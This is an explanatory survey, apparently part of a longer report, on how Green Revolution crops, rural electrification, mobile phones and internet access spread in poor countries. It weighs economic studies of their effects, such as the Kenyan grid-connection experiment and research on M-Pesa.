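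Economists call technology "appropriate" when it is designed for the climate, wages, skills and problems of the place that uses it. Crops are an unusually clear example because pests, soils and rainfall vary so much. Evenson and Gollin found that the American agricultural research system, despite its strength, had contributed almost none of the Green Revolution's crop varieties and very few of their ancestors. Japanese and European research contributed similarly little. Rich countries mattered mainly as donors, sources of earlier breeding knowledge and places where scientists trained.

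In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time in Africa by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of starting with local plants. African programmes released many of these varieties, but few farmers planted any except the wheat. IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural research, notes that some were less well adapted than traditional varieties and that others lacked the taste or texture people wanted. Suitable varieties became available in the 1980s, after breeders had begun developing crops specifically for African conditions.

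Shortages of water and fertiliser also held Africa back. The first semi-dwarfs suited irrigated land, and much African farming depends on rain. India had the same difficulty in its less favoured areas. Evenson and Gollin used a study of India which concluded that the first generation of semi-dwarf rice would have suited only about 35 percent of the country's irrigated and rain-fed rice land. Later, hardier generations raised this to more than 80 percent.

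Fertiliser use in sub-Saharan Africa was still very low in the 1990s. Evenson and Gollin attribute this to the continued use of traditional varieties, which respond poorly to fertiliser. The cause could also run the other way, since farmers have less reason to buy seed that needs fertiliser when fertiliser is expensive. Either way, a government could not solve the problem by supplying only the seed or only the fertiliser.

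Relative to the value of farm output, sub-Saharan Africa spent as much as Asia or more on research and on advice to farmers, so Evenson and Gollin do not think that African governments simply neglected research. They accept that institutions and policies failed in places, as in every region, but consider the crops and the lack of earlier research more important. Later events give this view some support. Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence that African adoption of modern crop varieties rose by as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades combined.

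### Whether the new crops widened gaps between countries

In *Agricultural Productivity and Income Divergence* (2021), the economist Kaixing Huang argues that the Green Revolution made about half of developing countries worse off. Huang compares two groups of poor countries whose incomes had followed almost the same path for centuries. In 1960, the countries that would later adopt the new crop varieties most widely were about 1.2 times as rich as the others. By 2016, they were 2.6 times as rich.

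Huang explains this through trade. As world grain prices fell, countries that had adopted few of the new varieties bought more food abroad. Their net imports of the main food crops rose from 5.9 percent of consumption in 1965 to 26.9 percent in 2000, while the share fell from 13.2 to 4.9 percent in countries with high adoption. Huang argues that the high-adoption countries also became better at manufacturing, so the others imported more factory goods and paid for them by exporting raw materials. Mining offered fewer chances than manufacturing to learn and improve. With less reward for education, families had more children and kept them in school for less time.

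To test this, Huang used data on 78 countries from 1960 to 2000. He measured each country's disadvantage as the gap between its adoption rate and the developing-world average, and checked the results using adoption rates predicted from soil and climate. He then estimated how much this disadvantage increased grain imports, and how much the extra imports reduced income. Finally, he added the direct benefit of any new varieties a country did have.

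Huang found that 38 countries gained an average of 66 percent of their 1960 income per person and 40 lost an average of 44 percent. The version published in 2024, as summarised by Peking University's China Agricultural Policy Research Center, found that the extra grain imports reduced income per person by about a third in countries with below-average adoption.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Gollin and colleagues, whose figures imply that even the least affected third of countries gained substantially. They also estimate that the Green Revolution narrowed some income gaps, raising income per person by 114 percent in the countries that were poorest in 1964 and by 88 percent in the richest third, because farming was a bigger part of poor economies. But they left out trade, the channel Huang focuses on, and assumed average yield gains in countries where adoption was far below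 average.

Huang's method has a weakness that affects his count of winners and losers. His comparison can show that countries with low adoption did worse than countries with high adoption. To count losses, he also needs a country that trade left unaffected, and he assumes this is one with the average adoption rate. If cheap grain helped the average country, some of his 40 losers would actually have gained a little. The harm from importing grain is also difficult to separate from the harm of not having better harvests, since the same countries had both.

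His measure of imports adds to the uncertainty. He uses logarithms, but negative numbers don't have them, so he records a net exporter as minus the logarithm of its exports. A country that goes from exporting $1 million of grain to importing $1 million then jumps from about −13.8 to 13.8. A country whose imports rise from $1 million to $100 million moves only from 13.8 to 18.4, although its trade has changed far more.

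There is fairly strong evidence that the Green Revolution made countries with suitable crops richer relative to the others. It is much less certain that it left 40 countries poorer than they would otherwise have been. Countries that import grain normally benefit when it is cheap, so Huang's conclusion holds only if the effects on schooling, births and industry were large enough to outweigh that benefit.

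### Environmental damage and small farms

Critics objected from early on that the new varieties encouraged heavy use of chemical fertiliser and irrigation. They also worried that farmers were giving up traditional varieties, which reduces crop diversity. Evenson and Gollin reply that breeders in poor countries could hardly have produced plants that needed less fertiliser or water than the best varieties in rich ones. They also ask what would have happened without the new varieties, with populations growing so fast.

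Their main finding, from simulations, is that without the new varieties, higher food prices would have led farmers in both rich and poor countries to plough up more land. Higher yields can also have the opposite effect, because they make farming more profitable, which can encourage a country that exports food to clear more forest. But Gollin and colleagues found that the land-saving effect was stronger in practice. Where new varieties would have raised yields by 10 percent on the same land and labour, countries used about 17 percent less land for food crops than they otherwise would have.

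This is a good answer to the charge that the Green Revolution destroyed natural habitats overall, but it has little bearing on the harm to people who live beside heavily fertilised fields or rely on wells where the water level is falling. None of the estimates of economic gains subtracts those harms. As for lost crop diversity, the large collections of traditional varieties that the centres built up for breeding preserve many of the plants' genes, but not the varied fields that farmers used to have.

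A second group of critics says the benefits went to larger farmers. *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the approach behind the Green Revolution "virtually guaranteed" that smallholders could not benefit, because scientists developed technology without enough regard for conditions on real farms, such as labour shortages. About 80 percent of the world's farms are smaller than two hectares.

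The criticism fits Africa in the 1960s and 1970s, where farmers rejected varieties that did not suit them, but it goes too far as a general claim. By 1998 modern varieties covered 82 percent of the land under the main crops studied in Asia, where most farms are small, and they could hardly have spread so widely without reaching smallholders. Evenson and Gollin accept that many poor farmers adopted late, but think it unreasonable to expect plant breeders to fix the distribution of income. That seems fair, but governments were still responsible for credit, irrigation and land rights, which affected who could use the seed.

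### What donor countries got back

Some rich countries also benefited from the varieties bred for poor ones. American breeders and farmers used wheat from CIMMYT and rice from the institute in the Philippines. In *Hidden harvest*, Pardey, Alston and colleagues (1996) compared US funding for this research with the resulting gains in US wheat and rice production, and concluded that the gains had repaid taxpayers' contributions many times over.

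Australia benefited too. IAASTD's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* cites estimates by the economist John Brennan that varieties from the two centres saved Australian producers $747 million between 1973 and 1984. Such figures depend on how much of a new variety's success the analyst credits to the centre that supplied one of its ancestors. Brennan's estimate counts only lower costs and leaves out the lower price Australia received for its wheat exports.

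These returns gave donors their own reason to keep paying, although the sums were small compared with government budgets. CGIAR spent $349 million in 1998, when it had almost 60 members and 16 centres. By 2021 its annual budget was nearly $1 billion.

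## Electric grids reach the rural poor, 1990s to 2026

In the 1990s, more than a century after the first power stations opened, many of the rural poor still lit their homes with candles or kerosene. Governments in Africa and Asia have since spent billions of dollars extending their grids to these households. The number of people without electricity has halved this century, from 1.35 billion to 675 million (Ritchie, 2026, *Number of people without electricity halved since 2000*). The evidence that the new connections made people richer is mixed. Studies in South Africa and Brazil found large benefits, but later ones in Kenya and India found little change in most of the places they examined.

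### Who still has no electricity

ESMAP's *Access to Electricity*, a chapter of the 2026 progress report from the World Bank and other agencies, counts 655 million people without electricity in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates a higher number, 730 million, and finds that it has barely changed since 2020.

The recent fall in the number of people without electricity has been almost entirely outside sub-Saharan Africa. In rural Central and Southern Asia, the number fell from 383 million in 2010 to 16 million in 2024. In sub-Saharan Africa, the total hardly changed, from 565 million to 563 million, and the region's share of the world's people without electricity rose from 49 to 86 percent. Between 2022 and 2024, about 42 million more people in the region got electricity each year, but population growth of 38 million a year offset most of that gain.

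Access to electricity also varies widely among African countries. Since 2010 Kenya and Rwanda have each raised the share of people with electricity by more than four percentage points a year, to 77 percent in Kenya and 72 percent in Rwanda. Chad has reached only 13 percent and South Sudan 5 percent.

Many people without electricity live close to a power line. ESMAP reports that in communities the grid had reached in Burundi, Liberia and Rwanda, only 31 to 38 percent of households had connected, because others could not afford the connection fee and the wiring.

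### What Kenyan households would pay

In *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) measured what a grid connection was worth to rural households. They studied 150 communities in western Kenya that already had a transformer but where about 95 percent of nearby households had no connection. The standard price of a connection was $398, and most rural Kenyans had incomes below $1,000 a year.

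The researchers picked half of the communities at random and worked with the government's rural electrification agency to offer a sample of households there a lower connection price for eight weeks. The offered price was zero in 25 communities, $171 in another 25, and $284 in the last 25. Nearly everyone took a free connection, compared with 24 percent at $171, about 7 percent at $284, and about 1 percent at the full price.

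From these acceptance rates, Lee and colleagues estimated that a connection was worth $147 to the average household. Supplying one cost $739 even if the whole community connected together, which spreads the cost of poles and wires over the most homes.

In surveys about 16 and 32 months after connection, the newly connected households owned more televisions and irons, spent about a dollar a month less on kerosene, and reported being more satisfied with their lives. But there was no measurable improvement in their assets, consumption, health or children's test scores. These households used about 11 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month, compared with an average of 190 in Nairobi.

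Families may have valued electricity at more than $147 but lacked the cash. In a hypothetical question, 58 percent said they would pay $171 if they had no deadline, but only 27 percent if they had to find the money within six weeks. Even the answers without a deadline imply an average value of about $447, still less than the cost, and people often overstate what they would pay. The free connections are better evidence, since those households paid no fee and their living standards still did not measurably rise, perhaps because they could not afford appliances.

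Lee and colleagues also calculated the value of a connection if incomes rose, credit became easier, transformers were reliable, connections were prompt and contractors did not overcharge. With all five improvements, a connection would be worth $83 more than it cost, but no single one would raise its value enough to cover the cost.

The Kenyan experiment is strong evidence about wiring poor people's homes, but much weaker evidence about the value of the first power line into a village. The agency had already given priority to market centres, secondary schools and clinics, so communities in both groups could have been benefiting from electricity in these places before the study began. VoxDev's *How communities benefit from rural electrification in Africa* (2025) suggests that such services may bring larger benefits than household connections in much of Africa.

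### Small and large villages in India

India accounted for over 80 percent of the world's growth in household grid connections between 2000 and 2016. Its national programme, launched in 2005, covered more than 400,000 villages and supplied businesses and public buildings as well as homes.

Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light?*, used an eligibility rule from the programme's first wave. A village qualified only if it had a neighbourhood of more than 300 people. Villages just above and just below that cutoff should have been alike in other ways, so a difference between them after 2005 was probably due to the programme. They compared more than 10,000 villages.

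Three to five years later, the villages above the line had more electricity but were no better off. Burlig and Preonas could rule out a rise of more than 2 percent in spending per person. But the programme had brought commercial power to only about one in 13 of the qualifying villages that lacked it. When Burlig and Preonas scaled the result up to estimate the effect of fully electrifying a village, they could rule out only gains above about 26 percent.

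They studied larger villages by comparing districts that joined the programme early with districts that joined later, and estimated the annual return on full electrification over 20 years. Part of the difference between villages comes from cost. The programme allowed 1.8 million rupees per village plus 2,200 rupees per household, so the cost per household drops steeply as villages get bigger. The middle column below assumes five people per household.

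| Village population | Up-front cost per household (rupees) | Estimated annual return (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32,200 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 11,200 | 13 |
| 2,000 | 6,700 | 33 |

Development banks commonly look for a return of 10 to 12 percent, so the middle case only just passes.

Larger villages also seem to have gained more from electricity. In those with over 3,000 people, the number of firms rose by about 10 percent and their employment by about 9 percent, but small villages had no such growth. A village of 300 people may have too few customers to support a workshop or a cold store.

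The 33 percent return is less certain than it looks because it is based on an estimate of how much households valued the electricity they used, rather than a measured rise in income. The direct estimate for larger villages suggests that spending per person nearly doubled, but it is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. The calculation also subtracts only the up-front costs, leaving out the heavy subsidies on the electricity that Indian utilities sold. The contrast between small and large villages is more convincing than the exact return for either.

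### Larger effects in South Africa and Brazil

After apartheid ended, South Africa's state utility connected about two million households for free by 2001. Dinkelman (2011), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, studied rural KwaZulu-Natal, where almost 80 percent of households cooked with wood. The utility tended to connect the cheapest places first, and power lines cost less to build on flat land, so Dinkelman used the slope of the land to predict which communities got electricity, much as Leknes and Modalsli used rivers in Norway.

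Dinkelman found that electricity raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points within five years, more than doubling it from about 7 percent. South Africans, mostly women, spent an average of two working days a week collecting firewood, and electric cooking freed some of that time. She also thinks electricity made it easier to run small businesses from home.

*Effects of rural electrification on employment* (Bensch, Gotz and Peters, 2020) found that slope was linked to employment even in areas without electricity, and that it affected where roads went. A flat community may have gained jobs because it got a road. This is a serious problem for Dinkelman's estimate, though it does not show that electricity had no effect.

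The Brazilian study covers a longer period and a much larger investment. Brazil had 2,359 kilometres of transmission lines in 1950 and 167,443 in 2000. In *Development Effects of Electrification*, Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013) simulated how the grid would have grown between 1960 and 2000 if engineers had considered only geography and cost. They used the simulated grid to predict where the real one went, so that political favouritism towards certain areas would not distort the results. They found large gains in housing values and in the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. In an earlier version (2011), they attributed the gains mainly to more productive workers rather than to people moving into electrified counties.

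These results have also been challenged. Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance, in *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"*, ran the simulation repeatedly and found that most runs predicted the real grid poorly. After they corrected coding errors, the main effects were no longer statistically significant in most runs. Both of the best-known studies that found large effects are therefore weaker evidence than they first appeared.

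### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement probably comes from these flaws in method, but the studies also measured different things. Brazil built power stations and supplied whole counties, including their factories, while the Kenyan experiment paid only for household connections. If a factory gets power and hires people from the next village, a county-level study includes their wages, which a comparison of neighbouring households can miss.

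The Kenyan communities were also smaller, averaging 535 people compared with roughly 1,200 in the South African ones. Burlig and Preonas found small effects in small villages and larger effects in big villages within a single country, so size could explain part of the gap between the older and newer studies' results.

The effect of electricity also depends on local industry. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019), a review of this research, describes a second study of the Indian programme, by Fetter and Usmani. The study found that electricity created more jobs outside farming in villages where a boom in the price of guar, a locally grown bean, gave people a reason to use more power.

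The difference in time span is the hardest to assess. The last Kenyan survey came less than three years after connection, while the Brazilian data cover 40 years. *Adoption of electricity in rural Rwanda 10 years after connection* addressed the objection that researchers had looked too early. Even after a decade, few households were using electrical appliances to earn money, and there was little sign of new businesses. More time alone does not seem to be enough to produce these gains, at least where people remain very poor.

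### Power cuts

A connection is less useful if the power keeps failing. During the Kenyan experiment, 29 of the 150 transformers had at least one long blackout, and these blackouts lasted four months on average. Households also waited 188 days for electricity after submitting the paperwork. In India, fewer than 5 percent of electrified villages had power 24 hours a day.

Power shortages also hurt factories. Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell (2016), in *How Do Electricity Shortages Affect Industry?*, estimated the damage to Indian manufacturers using changes in how much power hydroelectric dams could supply. Simply comparing places with more and fewer shortages could make shortages look harmless, because they can be worst where industry is growing fastest and demand outruns supply.

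An average level of power shortages reduced a plant's revenue by 5 to 10 percent. Productivity fell by much less, because a plant can store most of its materials until the power returns. When a mill stops for a day, its owner sells less cloth and pays for idle machines, but still has the cotton.

Small firms fare worse because small generators cost more to run per unit of power. In a VoxEU column, the same economists report that small plants' simulated profit losses were two to three times those of large plants. They also found some evidence that firms in electricity-intensive industries were less likely to open when shortages got worse, an effect not included in the 5 to 10 percent loss.

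Reliable power helps larger villages more than smaller ones. In Indian districts with at least ten hours of rural supply a day, Burlig and Preonas estimated that the return on electrification was 75 percent in villages of 2,000 people but stayed at 13 percent in villages of 1,000.

### What solar panels and batteries can run

Solar power lets a household get electricity without waiting for the grid. ESMAP estimates that small off-grid solar products served 449 million people in 2024, up from 385 million in 2023. About 35 percent of users already had a grid connection and kept solar as a backup. The International Renewable Energy Agency counts only 31 million people with solar home systems, partly because it leaves out those backups and many products from other sellers.

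pv magazine's *Slow progress on access to electricity in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025) reports that most of the solar systems sold have a capacity of 10 watts or less, too small to count as access under the IEA's definition. With five hours of strong sun, a 10-watt panel produces 50 watt-hours a day, or about 1.5 kilowatt-hours a month. A day's supply will charge a phone and run two 5-watt bulbs for about four hours, but a 2,000-watt kettle would use it up in a minute and a half.

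A battery can store midday power for the evening, when people need light, but it can't add to what the panel produces. A larger system with 1,000 watts of panels would produce about 150 kilowatt-hours a month under the same conditions, enough for a refrigerator and some tools if the battery and other equipment could handle the load. Mini-grids, which supply a village from its own small power station, can also support businesses. They served about 48 million people, according to the latest full estimate, from 2022.

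The main limit is therefore money. According to ESMAP, only 22 percent of households without electricity can afford the monthly payments on even a basic solar home system. Investment in off-grid solar fell by 30 percent in 2024, to $300 million. Energize's *Electricity access stagnates as Sub-Saharan Africa remains most affected* reports from IEA data that grids and mini-grids made almost 90 percent of new connections in 2024, though solar equipment from China reached Africa in record quantities in 2025.

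### Being connected and using power productively

A grid connection ends a household's adoption lag, but the household may still use very little electricity. An IEA analysis, which Progressive Review's *Global electricity* (2025) reposted from the news site Axios, found that access in sub-Saharan Africa rose from about 30 percent of people in 2012 to 50 percent in 2024, while average household consumption fell by about a quarter. Adding poorer households would lower the average even if existing customers did not cut back.

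In Kenya, the same electricity connection is worth far more to a household that uses more power. Lee and colleagues put its lifetime value at between $98 and $293 for a household using 10 kilowatt-hours a month. They put it at between $1,857 and $5,572 for one using 190 kilowatt-hours, the average in Nairobi, where households can afford more appliances.

When the United States began its rural electrification programme in 1935, its income per person was about eight times that of Kenya or India when they began theirs. It also lent families money for appliances and taught farmers to use electricity for cooling milk and spraying crops. Many recent programmes have supplied connections without such loans or training.

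The World Bank and the African Development Bank aim to connect 300 million more Africans to electricity by 2030, and have together pledged $53 billion. Poor households will value the light and phone charging even if they earn nothing from them. If the goal is to raise incomes, the evidence favours starting with larger villages and places that already have businesses, and making the supply there reliable. That would leave many of the poorest and most remote people waiting longest.

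## Mobile phones, 1990s to 2026: why they spread faster than earlier networks

Many rural households got a mobile phone years before they got electricity. Sub-Saharan Africa had fewer than two mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000 and 44 by 2010. Private companies built most of the networks and made money from customers who often spent very little at a time. Studies in India, Niger and Kenya found benefits for users, but the effect of phones on the income of whole countries is much harder to determine.

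### About ten years behind rich countries

Landlines hardly reached the poorest countries. IndexMundi's *Low income*, which republishes data from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives 0.15 lines per 100 people in 1966 and a peak of 1.84 in 2008.

Mobile phones passed that level within a few years. The World Bank's *Mobile Cellular Subscriptions in Low Income Countries* and its series for high-income countries have no figures for 2000 to 2014, so the table adds the bank's complete series for the least developed countries and for sub-Saharan Africa. The UN's list of least developed countries includes some, such as Bangladesh, that have left the World Bank's low-income group.

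| Mobile subscriptions per 100 people | 1999 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 30.5 | no data | no data | 122.7 | 141.6 |
| Low-income countries | 0.07 | no data | no data | 52.7 | 69.3 |
| Least developed countries | 0.1 | 5.0 | 33.2 | 66.7 | 86.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.0 | 12.0 | 44.1 | 73.3 | 90.4 |

High-income countries passed five mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 1995, and the least developed countries reached that level in 2005. High-income countries had about 30 in 1999, a level the least developed countries passed in 2010. The poorer group was therefore 10 or 11 years behind, a short delay compared with the generations that many countries waited for electricity. The growth was also widespread, and by 2010 only two of the 49 least developed countries still had fewer than five subscriptions per 100 people (ITU, 2011).

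In 1999 high-income countries had about 460 times as many mobile subscriptions per person as low-income countries. By 2025 they had twice as many, but the absolute gap had grown from 30 to 72 subscriptions per 100 people. According to ITU's *5G subscriptions already represent more than one-third of all mobile broadband subscriptions* (2025), many people hold several subscriptions, and some subscriptions belong to connected devices. The absolute gap is therefore the more misleading measure here, since it counts a rich person's second subscription the same as a poor person's first, which matters much more.

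Ownership is a better guide. ITU (2026) estimates that 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone in low-income countries, compared with more than 95 percent in high-income countries.

### Why phones reached places that landlines had not

A landline company has to run a wire to every customer, which is expensive in thinly populated districts, while a mobile tower covers everyone within several kilometres. Our World in Data attributes the spread of mobile phones among the rural poor to low and falling network costs, and to how easy the phones are to use for people with limited literacy.

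An operator could also build in stages, which had been much harder for power companies. It could put up towers in the capital first, then use the revenue to extend the network along the main roads.

Prepaid credit let people use mobile phones without a monthly contract, which usually requires a bank account or a credit history. Many poor people have neither. Prepaid customers buy a little airtime from a shop or street seller and can't make calls once it runs out, so the operator has no unpaid bills to chase. A farmer can spend more after the harvest and nothing in a bad month. In most countries only the caller pays, so a phone with no credit can still receive calls.

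Customers had to buy their own phones, but prices fell as manufacturers produced handsets in huge numbers for the world market. People who still could not afford one borrowed a relative's phone or paid a neighbour for each call. *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge* reports that 710 million people still go online through shared phones.

Landlines had usually been a state monopoly, often with long waiting lists. From the 1990s, most governments sold licences to private mobile operators, which had to compete for customers on price and coverage. Selling licences also spared governments most of the cost of building the networks.

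The effect of competition is difficult to measure because cheaper equipment and prepaid service arrived in most countries at about the same time. Ethiopia kept its state monopoly until 2022 and had far fewer phones per person than neighbouring Kenya. The lack of competition may explain this gap, but Ethiopia was also poorer.

### Leapfrogging and its limits

Economists use the term leapfrogging when a country adopts a newer technology without first building up the older one. IntelliNews' *Developing countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile phones* gives the examples of Ghana and Nigeria, where landlines stayed extremely rare. By about 2011, a larger share of homes had a mobile phone in Senegal than in Canada or the United States, according to *Information and Communications for Development 2012*.

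A country can build a mobile network without laying telephone wires to every home, but it still needs power for the towers and roads to reach them. Away from the grid, a small solar panel is enough to charge a phone, while towers run on diesel generators or on solar panels and batteries. Trucks have to deliver the diesel, and technicians need passable roads to make repairs. *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (Shanahan and Bahia, 2025) treats unreliable power as a continuing problem for network coverage.

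Operators also need enough customers. A tower beside a village of 300 people costs roughly as much to run as one beside a village of 3,000, but brings in far less money. The Indian electrification programme had the same problem with small villages.

Skipping landlines later put poor countries at a disadvantage in broadband. In rich countries, telephone companies could send early broadband over the wires they already had. Poor countries had few such wires, and according to ITU's 2025 figures, low-income countries have 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 39 in high-income ones. Most people in poor countries therefore depend on mobile networks for the internet, and they use little data on them. Data use averages 3.4 gigabytes a month per mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones, according to ITU. The gap in total data use must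 be larger, since many people in rich countries also have broadband at home.

### Fish in Kerala and grain in Niger

Before mobile phones came to Kerala, on India's south-west coast, a sardine fisherman had to choose a beach without knowing how many other boats were landing there. If there were too many, he might sell nothing, and the fish could spoil before he reached another market. *How the Mobile Phone brought down the price of Fish* (2007) describes a day in January 1997 when 11 fishermen at Badagara beach threw away their catches, although 27 buyers at markets within 15 kilometres would have taken the fish.

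Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, tracked sardine prices at 15 beach markets as mobile service spread along the coast between 1997 and 2001. Three stretches of coast got coverage at different times, so he could compare beaches that had just received it with beaches still waiting. Bad weather or higher fuel prices would probably have affected both.

Before they had mobile phones, fishermen sold almost entirely at their home beaches and wasted 5 to 8 percent of the catch. Once they could call ahead from their boats, about a third of them sold elsewhere. Prices along the coast became nearly equal and the waste stopped. Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 percent on average, while consumers paid about 4 percent less. Both groups could gain because people were eating fish that used to be thrown away. Some people would still have lost, such as shoppers who used to get very cheap fish when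 too many boats landed at their local beach.

The timing makes this convincing evidence about Kerala's sardines. But sardines are close to an ideal case for mobile phones, because they spoil fast and a boat can reach several markets in a morning. Even in Kerala, a fisherman who owes money to a buyer at home may not be free to sell to someone else.

Niger's grain markets are a harder test because millet keeps for months and traders must truck it long distances. Aker (2010), in *Information from markets near and far*, compared grain prices across pairs of markets as mobile service arrived between 2001 and 2006, and found that phones reduced the price differences between markets by 10 to 16 percent.

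The effect was stronger where transport cost more, probably because a trader without a phone had to make an expensive trip to learn the price. *Boosting Productivity in Sub-Saharan Africa*, drawing on an earlier version of Aker's research, gives a lower figure of at least 6.5 percent. It also reports that the largest drop came in the first four months of coverage. The price differences that remained probably reflected the cost of trucks and fuel, which better information does little to reduce.

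Smaller price differences did not necessarily raise farmers' incomes. By 2008, mobile networks covered about 90 percent of the agricultural markets studied in Niger but only about 44 percent of the population. Traders therefore had phone service before many farmers did and may have kept part of the gain. People in towns where grain had been expensive probably benefited too.

### Mobile money in Kenya

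Phones also gave people without bank accounts a way to send and save money. Mobile money works without a bank branch or an internet connection (Our World in Data, 2025). The best-known service is M-Pesa, which the Kenyan operator Safaricom launched in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, usually a shopkeeper, who adds the amount to the customer's phone account. The customer can then send money to a relative by text message, and the relative collects cash from another agent. Safaricom charges a fee, but the transfer is quicker and safer than sending cash by bus.

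The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack studied mobile money's effect on poverty in *The Long-Run Poverty and Gender Impacts of Mobile Money* (2016). They surveyed Kenyan households several times between 2008 and 2014 and counted the M-Pesa agents near each home. They compared households that had gained many nearby agents by 2010 with those that had gained few.

By 2014, households in places that had gained more agents were consuming more per person. From this difference, Suri and Jack estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of all Kenyan households, out of poverty. Households headed by women gained most. Suri and Jack also estimated that 185,000 women had moved from farming into business. They think M-Pesa helped people save and get through bad times, for instance by letting relatives send money quickly after an illness or a failed harvest.

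Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere disputed these findings in the *Review of African Political Economy* in 2019. They argued that Suri and Jack had ignored new businesses that failed or took customers from existing ones. They also pointed to the debts people built up through phone loans, and to the profits that Safaricom's shareholders took out of poor communities.

Lost customers could considerably affect the estimate of M-Pesa's effect on poverty. Suppose a woman opens a stall and takes half of another stall's trade. If both families live in an area with many agents, the survey can record both the gain and the loss. If the other stallholder lives in an area with few agents, her loss makes that area poorer, so M-Pesa looks more beneficial than it was.

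Safaricom's profits are a weaker objection to the estimate. Households had already paid the fees out of their income, so the consumption figures largely account for them. The profits affect how Kenyans and foreign shareholders divided the gain, which is a separate question from whether users became less poor. Phone loans were still fairly new in 2014, so the last survey could not have captured most of the debt problems that came later.

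Another uncertainty is that agents may have chosen neighbourhoods that were about to prosper anyway, which data on past growth can't completely rule out. M-Pesa probably helped many families cope with emergencies, but the figure of 194,000 households is much less certain.

### What growth regressions can show

Economists often use a growth regression to estimate how phones affect national income. It tests whether countries with more phones grew faster, after allowing for differences in schooling, investment and other factors.

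A regression like this can show whether phones and growth are correlated, and whether the link is stronger in poor countries. It is much less able to show that phones caused the growth, because people also buy more phones when their incomes rise, and a government that opens telecoms to competition may also be reforming banks and ports. Following each country over time controls for fixed differences such as geography, but not for other changes that happened as phones spread. Phones spread across Africa in the 2000s, for example, when high commodity prices were also raising incomes in many of the same countries.

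National income also leaves out some of the gains to phone users. A trader who phones ahead and avoids a wasted journey is better off, but the bus company sells one fewer ticket.

allAfrica's *Only 9 Percent of Africans Now Remain Outside Internet Coverage* (2026) reports an estimate by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, that the industry contributed $240 billion to Africa's economy in 2025, or 7.8 percent of its output. Africa would not necessarily have been 7.8 percent poorer without phones, because some of the industry's workers and capital would have gone into other businesses.

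### People who have a signal but do not use it

GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) divides people who don't use mobile internet into those who live outside the range of a mobile broadband network (the coverage gap) and those who live within range of one (the usage gap).

According to GSMA (2026), 4.8 billion people used mobile internet on their own device at the end of 2025 and 3.4 billion did not. Of those 3.4 billion, 3.1 billion lived within range of a network. This usage gap was about ten times as large as the coverage gap, the 0.3 billion people who lived out of range. Some of the 3.4 billion get online through shared phones or fixed connections, which helps explain why ITU counts only 2 billion people offline in 2026.

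Africa's coverage gap has shrunk quickly. In 2014, about half the population outside the Mediterranean countries had no mobile broadband signal. The share was 25 percent in 2019 and is now 9 percent, allAfrica reports. Use has lagged far behind coverage. allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026) cites GSMA figures showing that 92 percent of Africans are covered but only 28 percent use mobile internet on their own devices. Most of the rest already have coverage, so new towers would do little for them.

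In GSMA's surveys, the main obstacle is the price of a handset. At the end of 2025, a basic internet phone cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 percent of a month's income, and the poorest fifth in sub-Saharan Africa 76 percent.

Handsets are also getting more expensive. Starting from the third quarter of 2025, memory prices took only two quarters to more than double, and they rose another 80 to 90 percent in the second quarter of 2026. GSMA attributes the increase to demand from AI data centres and expects phones under $100 to be affected most. It had calculated that a $30 smartphone could be affordable for almost 1.6 billion people, but it no longer considers that price achievable. The number of new mobile internet users had already fallen from 190 million in 2024 to 160 million in 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices.

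GSMA represents mobile operators, so it has some reason to stress the price of handsets over the price of its members' services. Data is also expensive in the least developed countries, where ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan at 6.1 percent of average income, about three times the widely used target of 2 percent.

A lack of digital skills is the next most common barrier. People who can't read can still make a call but struggle with most websites and apps. Others see little reason to pay for the internet when it has few services in their language or for their area. Worries about safety also put some people off.

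Women in low- and middle-income countries are 12 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet. TelecomLead's *1.5 bn Women Use Mobile Internet, But 810 mn Remain Offline* reports that 65 percent of women in these countries use it, compared with 74 percent of men. More than two-thirds of the 810 million women who do not use it live in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, according to GSMA's *810 million women still not using mobile internet* (2026). The gap between rural and urban areas is wider. Devex's *Why are 3.4 billion people still offline* reports that rural adults in low- and middle-income countries are 25 percent less likely than urban adults to use mobile internet.

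## The internet, 1995 to 2026: access, jobs and free services

The internet has spread more slowly than mobile phones did. In 1995 less than 1 percent of the world's people were online. By 2026, according to ITU, 76 percent were, or 6.3 billion people, with shares of 93 percent in high-income countries and 32 percent in low-income ones. Better connections seem to have created jobs in parts of Africa, and India and the Philippines have used them to build large export industries. Users everywhere also get free services such as search and messaging, but little of this benefit appears in national income.

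### Speed, data and price

The figure for low-income countries is uncertain. *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025) put the share of people online at 23 percent, but ITU revises its estimates for earlier years when it gets new data, so the rise to 32 percent is not one year's growth. The same report gave 34 percent for the least developed countries. High-income countries were at about that level in 2001, so the least developed countries were nearly 25 years behind, compared with 10 or 11 years for mobile phones.

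The gap in what people can do online is much wider. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) gives these figures:

| Income group | People online, 2024 (%) | Median fixed download speed, 2024 (megabits per second) | Data traffic per person, 2023 (gigabytes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 93.4 | 143 | 1,400 |
| Upper-middle | 80.7 | 74 | 400 |
| Lower-middle | 54.0 | below 25 | 100 |
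| Low | 26.5 | below 25 | 5 |

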